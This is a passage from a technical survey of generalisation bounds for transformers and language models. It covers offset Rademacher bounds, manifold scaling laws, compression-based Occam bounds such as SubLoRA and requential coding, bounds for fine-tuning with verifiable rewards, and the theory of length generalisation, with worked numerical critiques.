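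where the σᵢ are random signs, zᵢ is the i-th example and β is a positive constant. Here g is the excess loss, which is the loss of one function minus the loss of the best one. Without the term containing β, this would be the ordinary Rademacher complexity. The extra term penalises functions with a large excess loss, which would otherwise fit the random signs most easily.

In a class of N functions, those with mean square v can match the random signs to a degree of about √(2v ln N/n), and the penalty subtracts βv. The difference is largest at v = ln N/(2β²n), where it equals ln N/(2βn). With ln N = 100, n = 10,000 and β = 1, this maximum is 0.005, compared with about 0.14 for functions with mean square 1 and no penalty.

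For an infinite class, Li and colleagues use a cover of radius ε. If the class contains the best function, their bound on the expected excess risk is

(2M/n)(1 + ln N(ε)) + 8κε,

where κ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and M depends on κ and the norm limits. The formula leaves ε free, and the rate depends on how fast ln N grows as ε shrinks.

With a norm-based cover, ln N(ε) is proportional to 1/ε². The bound is then a multiple of 1/(nε²) plus a multiple of ε, and its smallest value is proportional to n^(−1/3). With a million examples and both multiples equal to 1, this is about 0.019, compared with 0.001 for 1/√n. The published norm-based theorem avoids this rate only because it uses ln ln N(ε) where it should use ln N(ε). Once corrected, its rate is worse than that of the older norm-based bounds, which also limit the excess risk.

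A rank-based cover gives a fast rate because ln N(ε) grows only like ln(1/ε). Setting ε = 1/n makes the bound proportional to (ln n)/n. But this rate is multiplied by the number of free weights. Li and colleagues take their count from an earlier version of Truong's paper, in which ln N(ε) was proportional to r and did not include the width.

That count is too small. A matrix of rank 1 has the form uaᵀ, and its output at each of the d basis vectors is u times the corresponding entry of a. These d entries can all vary independently. Truong's current version includes the missing factor. With it, the count for 24 layers with three 1,024 × 1,024 matrices of rank 64 is about 9.1 million, compared with 75 million at full rank.

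Noisy labels can also prevent the excess risk from shrinking like 1/n. Suppose every input is the same and the label is 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/(2√n) and −1 otherwise. The loss is the absolute error, and the network can output any number from −1 to 1. The best output is 1. If the training data contain more labels of −1 than of 1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent, minimising the training loss gives an output of −1 and the excess risk is 2/√n. The expected excess risk is therefore about 0.32/√n.

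With a million examples, this is 0.00032. The formula of Li and colleagues gives only about 0.00013 for M = 4, κ = 1 and ε = 1/n, so it fails here, although they list the absolute error among the losses it covers. Their proof treats the excess loss as non-negative for each training example, but with noisy labels it is non-negative only on average.

Fast rates normally require the Bernstein condition, which says that the variance of the excess loss is at most proportional to its mean. Li and colleagues present the offset method as a way to avoid assuming this condition explicitly. For squared error and bounded labels, the condition holds if the class contains the true regression function, so a rate of (ln n)/n remains plausible in that case.

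They also extend the bounds to inputs of unlimited length by shortening any input longer than a chosen limit. If the probability that an input is longer than x falls like x^(−b), they obtain a rate of about n^(−(b−2)/(b−1)). For b = 3, the rate is 1/√n again.

### Data with few dimensions

The bounds based on rank and singular values depend on the weights but barely on the data. Real data often occupy a small part of the input space, so a learner has fewer regions to learn about. The usual model is a manifold, a smooth curved surface of dimension D inside a space with many more coordinates. For example, a circle in the plane has D = 1.

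Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, use this model to explain why the test loss of language models falls like a power of the amount of training data. They assume that the target function changes by at most a constant times the distance between two inputs raised to the power s, with s between 0 and 1. For s = 1 the function is Lipschitz. They prove that a transformer of suitable size, with the lowest possible training loss, has an expected squared error of at most about

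n^(−2s/(2s+D)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of input coordinates does not affect the exponent. In the theorem the training labels have no noise, so the squared error is also the excess risk.

The exponent comes from a trade-off between approximation error and estimation error. Storing one value for each cell of width about ε^(1/s) is enough to approximate the target to within ε. This takes about ε^(−D/s) cells and a similar number of weights. Estimating that many weights from n examples adds a squared error of about ε^(−D/s)/n to the squared approximation error ε². The sum is smallest at ε = n^(−s/(2s+D)), which gives the rate above. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's rate for kernel regression on a manifold has the same exponent.

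For s = 1 and D = 15, halving the squared error takes about 360 times as much data. If D were 768, the width of a small language model, it would take about 10¹¹⁶ times as much.

To test the exponent, Havrilla and Liao trained models with 125 million parameters on OpenWebText (web pages), database code and simple synthetic stories. They estimated D from the distances between neighbouring token vectors in a trained model's last layer and assumed s = 1, which predicts an exponent of 2/(2 + D). The measured exponents were between 0.1 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions. The synthetic stories had the lowest estimated dimension, and models trained on them improved fastest with more data, as the theory predicts.

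An error of 0.02 matters when the exponent is 0.1. The estimate of D also depends on the model used to measure it. On OpenWebText it was 15.6 with vectors of width 768 and 18.7 with width 1,536, which lowers the predicted exponent from 0.114 to 0.097.

The theory was less accurate for model size, where it predicts an exponent of 2/D, or about 0.13 for D = 15.6, while the published value for GPT-2 is 0.076. Published exponents for data also imply very different dimensions. The exponent of 0.095 for GPT-2 corresponds to D = 19, and 0.28 for Chinchilla, a later language model, corresponds to D = 5. Both models were trained on text, so the difference probably comes more from how researchers fitted the curves than from the data.

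Havrilla and Liao's construction uses ReLU attention, and its total depth grows as ε shrinks. Shi and Liao (2026), in *Learning Theory of Transformers*, obtain nearly the same rate, n^(−2s/(2s+D)) ln n, with ordinary softmax attention and only two transformer blocks. Their result allows noisy labels but requires them to be bounded.

They place centres cᵢ so that small balls around them cover the data, and approximate the target g by a weighted average of its values at the centres. The weights are a softmax of −m‖x − cᵢ‖², where m controls how quickly they fall with distance. Expanding the square gives

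−m‖x − cᵢ‖² = 2m x·cᵢ − m‖cᵢ‖² − m‖x‖².

The last term is the same for every centre, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining scores are linear in x, and an attention head can compute them as dot products. For example, with centres at 0 and 1, m = 20 and x = 0.25, the scores are 0 and −10, so the nearer centre gets 99.995 per cent of the weight.

Each token represents one centre. The first block calculates the scores and the values g(cᵢ), and a single head in the second block takes the weighted average of the values. The weights form a partition of unity, meaning that they always add up to 1. Because they depend only on ordinary distances, the same construction works on a curved surface without dividing it into a grid.

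The generalisation part of the proof again relies on a parameter count, in which the size of the weights appears only inside a logarithm. This logarithmic dependence is essential because the permitted weights grow like ε^(−2D/s). Ignoring constants, for D = 15, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the construction needs 10¹⁵ tokens and allows weights of about 10³⁰, which would make a norm-based bound useless. The number of tokens also has to grow with the number of training examples, whereas a real transformer's architecture stays fixed during training.

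Shi and Liao looked for similar attention patterns in a small transformer with 128 tokens, trained on 1,024 examples to learn eight piecewise-linear functions on a circle. They simplified the second block so that its output was just an attention-weighted average. After training, 25 of the 127 tokens available to this average had substantial weight. Many of these were active only in one part of the circle, and their weights fell off smoothly on both sides. The training procedure did not specify where each token should be active. A circle has only one dimension, however, and the number of such regions needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with D.

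## Bounds from compressing the trained model or sampling its parameters

The Occam bound depends on the length of the trained network's description in a code fixed in advance, whereas covers, norms and ranks describe a whole class of networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) used the Occam bound to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models.

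### Whole documents as examples

The tokens in a text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one example. Its loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole document, divided by the number of tokens. A bound is vacuous if it exceeds log₂V, the loss of a model that assigns the same probability to all V tokens in its vocabulary. For GPT-2, this is 15.62 bits per token.

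The Occam bound needs a loss with an upper limit, which prediction smoothing provides by mixing the model's predictions p_θ with uniform guessing:

p(token) = (1 − α) p_θ(token) + α/V.

No token now has a probability below α/V, and the possible losses span a range of width

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

For GPT-2 with α = 0.1, Δ is 18.8 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. A smaller α adds less to the loss but widens the range. Because α counts as part of the model's description, one can choose it after training.

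The Occam bound now applies, with its square root multiplied by Δ and n equal to the number of documents. The training set, OpenWebText, has over 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. Keeping the gap below 1.5 bits then requires a description of at most about 147,000 bits (18 kilobytes), or one bit for every 840 of GPT-2 small's 124 million weights.

Rounding the weights of a finished model cannot get anywhere near this, so Lotfi and colleagues trained models that were easy to describe from the start. Their method, SubLoRA, writes the weights as

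θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw).

Here θ₀ is the random starting point and w is a short vector of trained numbers. The fixed random matrix P expands w into the entries of several pairs of thin matrices. LoRA multiplies each pair to get a low-rank change to one weight matrix in the attention layers or the output layer. A computer can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed, so the description needs only w and a few settings. Near the end of training, the method rounds the entries of w to a few levels, and a standard code then gives the most common levels the fewest bits.

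Computing the training loss on every document would have taken three days on eight GPUs, while computing it on a random sample of 10,000 documents took 45 minutes on one. Sampling adds a term of about 0.23 bits to the bound for Δ = 18.8 and δ = 0.05.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Bound (bits per token) | Loss on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA without the random projection | 13.09 | 11.21 |
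| Random projection without LoRA | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The SubLoRA bound is only 1.6 bits above the loss on validation text, but the model it applies to often writes ungrammatical sentences. The ordinary model is far better, but its bound is vacuous. The SubLoRA bound on accuracy guarantees that the model's first choice for the next token is right at least 3.6 per cent of the time.

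Lotfi and colleagues also trained larger versions, with up to 849 million parameters, and concluded that larger models are more compressible. The evidence is weak, because the bounds for the larger models lie between 11.95 and 12.10 bits with no steady trend, and the smallest model has the best bound for having the right token among its top 100 choices. But they searched thoroughly for good training settings only for the smallest model, so the bounds for the others could probably be lower.

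Another test shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, which left the model with little more than a bag of words. The bounds became looser, and the one for the model's first choice became vacuous. Some of what the original bounds guarantee therefore depends on word order.

### Tokens as examples

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens instead of documents. For each token, take the expected loss given the preceding tokens and subtract the actual loss. Whatever came before, this difference has mean zero, so the running total is a martingale. Azuma's inequality gives such totals the same kind of limit that Hoeffding's gives for independent numbers. For m tokens x₁, …, x_m, every model h in the code then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

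(1/m) Σᵢ E[loss of h on token i | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁] ≤ training loss + Δ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The left side is the average loss over every context in the training text, with only the next token redrawn from the true distribution for each context. It therefore differs from the expected loss on a new document, where the contexts would also be new.

The difference can be large. Suppose that each document records a million flips of one coin, which lands heads either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, with both kinds of coin equally likely. The model is trained on a single document, from a 90 per cent coin. A model that always gives heads a probability of 0.9 has a very short description and a training loss of about 0.47 bits per flip. The token bound is close to this value, which is correct because redrawing the flips in that document would give the same loss. But on new documents the model's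 average loss is 1.74 bits per flip, worse than the 1 bit from always giving heads a probability of 0.5. Training on many documents prevents this failure, but the token bound does not depend on the number of documents.

Lotfi and colleagues defend the measure by pointing out that most contexts leave the next token quite uncertain, so a model cannot do well just by repeating what followed in training. They also estimated the left side for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is a weak test, because larger models do better on both.

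With billions of tokens, the bound can still be useful when the model's description is much longer. Rounding the weights of ordinary pretrained models, which generate normal text, is then enough compression. The LLaMA2 models below use about 2 bits per weight.

| Model | Text | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
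| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Within each family, larger models predict text better but have looser bounds, because the description of the model grows in proportion to the number of weights while the amount of text stays the same. With Δ at about 18 bits, the description adds roughly 1.2 bits to the bound for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.6 bits for the largest. These bounds therefore show that large models generalise to some extent, but do not explain why they generalise better than small ones.

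Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences, have much weaker bounds than GPT-2's figure of about 7.6. The best chain used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5. With four preceding tokens, the chain had to store so many counts that its bound rose to 22.4, while a GPT-2 model restricted to four tokens reached 7.9. Extending GPT-2's context from 4 tokens to 1,024 improved the bound by only 0.3 bits, so the bound provides little information about long-range structure.

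### Models trained with 20 tokens per parameter

In practice, developers train larger models on more data. The compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) study models trained at this ratio. If each weight takes b bits, the description length per token is about C = b ln 2/20 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), regardless of model size.

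Azuma's inequality gives a gap proportional to √C. It uses only the range of possible losses, whereas Freedman's inequality gives a smaller limit when losses usually stay close to their expected values. Using it requires the variance of the loss, which depends on the unknown distribution of text. Finzi and colleagues prove a version that needs only the training data. It replaces the unknown expected loss at each position with the average loss the model would have if its own predictions generated the next token. The resulting bound is

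expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + s√C + √(2C) + q,

where s measures how much the loss varies, √(2C) is the cost of smoothing, and q is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights. As in the earlier token bound, the expected loss is an average over training contexts.

For 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, C is about 1/9. The four terms after the training loss are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. Azuma's inequality would give 2.6 nats for the main term alone. With a typical training loss of 2 nats, the bound guarantees that the model's expected loss is below about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing.

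Finzi and colleagues calculated the bound for the Pythia models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They chose versions close to the compute-optimal ratio and rounded the weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding damaged it too much. The bound improved with model size because the training loss, the variation in loss and the rounding error all fell. The two largest parts of the gap, C ln V and √(2C), stayed the same.

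For the guaranteed gap to vanish, the number of bits per weight has to fall as models grow. Training curves give indirect evidence that it could. The area between a model's training curve and its final loss is a rough estimate of how much information the model has absorbed from the data. If the reducible part of the loss after k tokens falls like k^(−β), this area grows like D^(1−β), where D is now the total number of tokens. With β = 0.37, ten times as much data gives only 4.3 times as much information. But the area is only an estimate, and it doesn't provide an actual code of that length. For the Pythia models, it also gives looser bounds than rounding does, and the curves suggest that it would give tighter ones only above roughly 20 billion parameters.

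### A code for the training process

The later paper *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a valid code by recording how to repeat a model's training. The sender and receiver hold identical copies of a "student" model, and the sender also has a "teacher" trained on real text. At each step, both copies of the student generate the same numbered list of possible training batches from their own predictions, using a shared random seed. The sender picks one batch so that the chosen batch follows the teacher's distribution, and records its number. Both copies then train on that batch. The receiver doesn't need the teacher or the real text.

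Encoding a step takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits in expectation, plus an overhead that is negligible for large batches. Suppose the student thinks a coin is fair and the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.6. Recording a particular flip takes 1 bit, but conveying a flip that only has to follow the teacher's distribution takes about 0.03 bits when one message covers many flips. The code is short because it contains only what the student still has to learn, not the randomness in the text.

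At 20 tokens per parameter, Qiu and colleagues obtained codes of around 1 bit per parameter, a rate that fell as a power of model size. Using the theorem of Finzi and colleagues, they got tighter bounds than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding did not increase the loss. For character-level models of OpenWebText, the bound on the generalisation gap fell to 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters, while uniform guessing among the 96 characters has a loss of 4.56 nats. Larger models also had shorter codes at equal loss, which is much stronger evidence than the small differences between the SubLoRA bounds that larger models are more compressible.

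The guarantee applies to the student, which learns from the teacher's distribution, and not to an ordinary model trained directly on text. Finding the right batches would take time exponential in the divergence. Qiu and colleagues measure the divergence instead of searching, because a bound only requires that the code exists.

They also trained on the same 100 million tokens many times. The bound was lowest after about one pass through the data and then rose, which they interpret as predicting overfitting. Part of the rise may instead occur because the code gets longer with every training step, even when the student forgets things it learned earlier.

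### Bounds for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning needs a much shorter code, because the code only has to describe the change to the pretrained weights. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to models that learn from automatically checked answers, for example to maths problems. The model samples its answers at random, so its score varies even when the question and the weights stay the same. They rewrite sampling as a deterministic calculation on the question and random noise whose distribution does not depend on the model, then treat the noise as part of the data.

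One method first trains a teacher in the usual way, then trains a much more restricted student to imitate it and rounds the student's few trained numbers to five levels. The student's description takes up roughly a kilobyte, which lowers the accuracy guaranteed by the bound by 7 to 8 per cent when there are 456,285 maths questions. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the guaranteed accuracy in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 9 to 51 per cent above the base model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's own.

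These are the tightest guarantees so far for a model of practical use, but each covers only one narrow skill. They also require a base model that does not depend on the training questions. This is hard to check for public collections of maths and code, because the questions may have been in the pretraining data.

### Why trained models are compressible

Compression bounds can distinguish networks trained on real labels from networks that have memorised random ones, which many norm-based bounds cannot do. For almost all random two-class labellings of n inputs, a network that has memorised the labels takes close to n bits to describe. Its Occam bound is then at least about √(ln 2/2) ≈ 0.59, above the real gap of 0.5. A network with the same architecture trained on real labels can have a much shorter description, and so a smaller bound.

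The bounds take this short description as given and do not explain why training finds a network that has one. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they infer low complexity from the shape of the training curve without explaining that shape. The structure of the data clearly matters. When Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences and rounded the weights more and more coarsely, the models lost accuracy on random sequences far sooner than on sequences generated by short formulas. But even when the data has a short description, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a model that has one.

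One possible explanation is that many different weight settings compute the same simple function. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) accounts for this by replacing the probability P of one weight setting in ln(1/P) with the total probability of all settings that give the same loss on every input. In an exhaustive test with 3 × 3 matrices of two-valued weights, at two levels of activation precision, this reduced the description length from 10 bits to 8.4. With three possible values per weight, it fell from 15.3 bits to 11.9.

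Reordering a network's hidden units is a minor source of such duplicates. A feed-forward block with 1,024 inputs, hidden units and outputs has 2.1 million weights, or 8.4 million bits at 4 bits each. Its hidden units have 1,024! orderings, all of which compute the same function. Counting these orderings as one network saves log₂(1,024!) ≈ 8,800 bits, about 0.1 per cent of the total. If duplicates explain most of the compressibility, they must come mainly from other sources, such as weights that have no effect on the output.

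### Sampling weights until they fit

This explanation can be made precise for a learner that picks weights at random. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn compare two idealised learners for transformers with finite-precision weights. One may return any network that fits the training data perfectly. The other, called Guess & Check, repeatedly draws all the weights uniformly at random until a network fits perfectly. In both cases, a smaller transformer computes the target exactly, so a perfect fit is always possible.

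For the any-fit learner, the union bound over all |H| networks applies. A network that is wrong on more than a share ε of new strings fits n training strings with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn). With probability at least 1 − δ, no such network fits if

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For Guess & Check, let q be the probability that random weights compute the target function. Networks that fit the training data have a total probability of at least q. Those that fit despite an error rate above ε have an expected total probability of at most exp(−εn). The chance of returning one of them is therefore at most exp(−εn)/q, and it is enough to have

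n ≥ (ln(1/q) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This bound replaces the size of the class with how common the target function is among random networks, which is the same quantity that Eamaz and Soltanalian use.

To estimate q, suppose the student has L layers of width d and the target needs only L′ layers of width d′. The student can compute the target with d′ of its units in each layer. The weights leading into these units must have the right values, including zeros that block signals from the other units. That is roughly dd′ weights per layer. Most other weights are free, because they affect only units that the output ignores. With an alphabet of a letters, and leaving out constants, the number of training strings is proportional to the following counts:

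- For any fitting network, Ld² + ad.
- For Guess & Check, L′d′² + dd′(L + L′) + ad.

For a student with 12 layers and width 1,024, a target with 2 layers and width 16, and 50 letters, the first count is 12.6 million and the second is about 281,000. Doubling the student's width roughly quadruples the first count but only doubles the second. The student's size still matters for Guess & Check, but much less when the target is simple.

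Nobody could run this learner, because if 281,000 weights of 16 bits each must have particular values, a suitable network turns up only once in about 2^4,500,000 draws. Henry and colleagues use it as an imperfect model of gradient descent because they think ordinary training also favours functions that many weight settings compute. Their bound shows what would follow from such a preference, but not whether gradient descent has it for large transformers. The bound is also limited because it requires a perfect fit, and no model predicts every next word in natural text.

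### Strings longer than those in training

Like all the standard bounds, those of Zhu and colleagues assume that new data come from the training distribution. They no longer hold when a fine-tuned model is given a different kind of question, unless labelled examples of that kind are available. Theory does exist for one change in distribution, which is a change in length. A model trained on short strings may have to handle longer ones, and no number of short examples is enough if none of them show the relevant behaviour. For example, if the task is to detect whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet, a model that always answers "no" is right on every string of up to 14 letters.

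Henry and colleagues prove that a sufficient training length exists for transformers with fixed precision, a causal mask and no positional encodings. For any two such networks, there is a length C such that if they agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings. The proof builds a finite automaton that reads a string letter by letter and records whether the two networks have disagreed. With fixed precision, the automaton can never return to a state it has left, so any path through it changes state a limited number of times. C is an upper limit on that number, so if the networks disagree on any string, they disagree on one of at most C letters.

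With random training strings, length C is only just enough. In any state that it can still leave, the automaton moves on with probability at least 1/a per letter, so a string of length T completes C moves with probability at least

p(T) = Pr(Binomial(T, 1/a) ≥ C).

The published bound on the error rate for all longer strings is proportional to 1/(n·p(T)), where n is the number of training strings. Below length C, p(T) is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee. The table shows the results for a two-letter alphabet and C = 10. The last two columns compare the requirements for reaching the same error rate, scaled so that the number of very long strings needed is 1.

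| Training length T | p(T) | Strings needed | Total letters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 52 | 622 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 40 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed 600-fold. In general, increasing the length from C to aC reduces that number by a factor exponential in C. Beyond about 25 letters, longer strings help little here, and it is better to use the same number of letters for more strings. Henry and colleagues also construct tasks for which the error itself scales like 1/(n·p(T)), so a better proof could not remove the trade-off in general.

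They tested the predictions on small transformers trained with an ordinary optimiser. The tasks were to detect a given number of alternating blocks of letters, to detect whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared, and to list which letters have already followed the current one. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, kept only networks that fitted the training data perfectly, and tested the trade-off on strings five times as long as those in training.

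More complex targets needed longer strings and more of them, and longer strings often reduced the total number of letters required. The student's size had relatively little effect. This fits Guess & Check better than the any-fit bound, though even Guess & Check seems to overstate how much the student's size matters. The evidence on target size is less clear, because the larger targets were also harder versions of each task and could have needed more data for that reason alone.

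The experiments support the general pattern, but not the size of the bounds. One of the two published formulas for C grows like the number of possible weight values raised to the power of the head width plus one. For 16-bit weights and heads of width 64, that is 2¹⁰⁴⁰, or about 10³¹³ letters. The other formula avoids this factor but grows very quickly with alphabet size. Henry and colleagues say that realistic numerical bounds may require training at much lower precision.

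### Why a general length bound cannot be computed

This result requires fixed precision. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable length bound exists for transformers with two or more layers if attention can use more precision on longer inputs. The proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, whose programs correspond to transformers of this kind. Only finitely many programs have a given size, so some training length is enough to tell them all apart. But no algorithm can calculate that length, or even an upper limit on it, from the program size.

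The proof is by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, one could check whether a program ever answers "yes" by testing all strings up to the calculated length. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a two-layer program that answers "yes" only to strings whose letter counts encode a solution. The check would then decide whether any given equation has a solution. Matiyasevich had already proved that no algorithm can do this, settling Hilbert's tenth problem.

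This is a worst-case result, and many particular transformers generalise to longer inputs. It also assumes that the learner sees every string up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly, so limited data or imperfect training would not make a guarantee easier to obtain. For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues find that a length exponential in the size of the corresponding program is always enough, and that some programs require exponential length.
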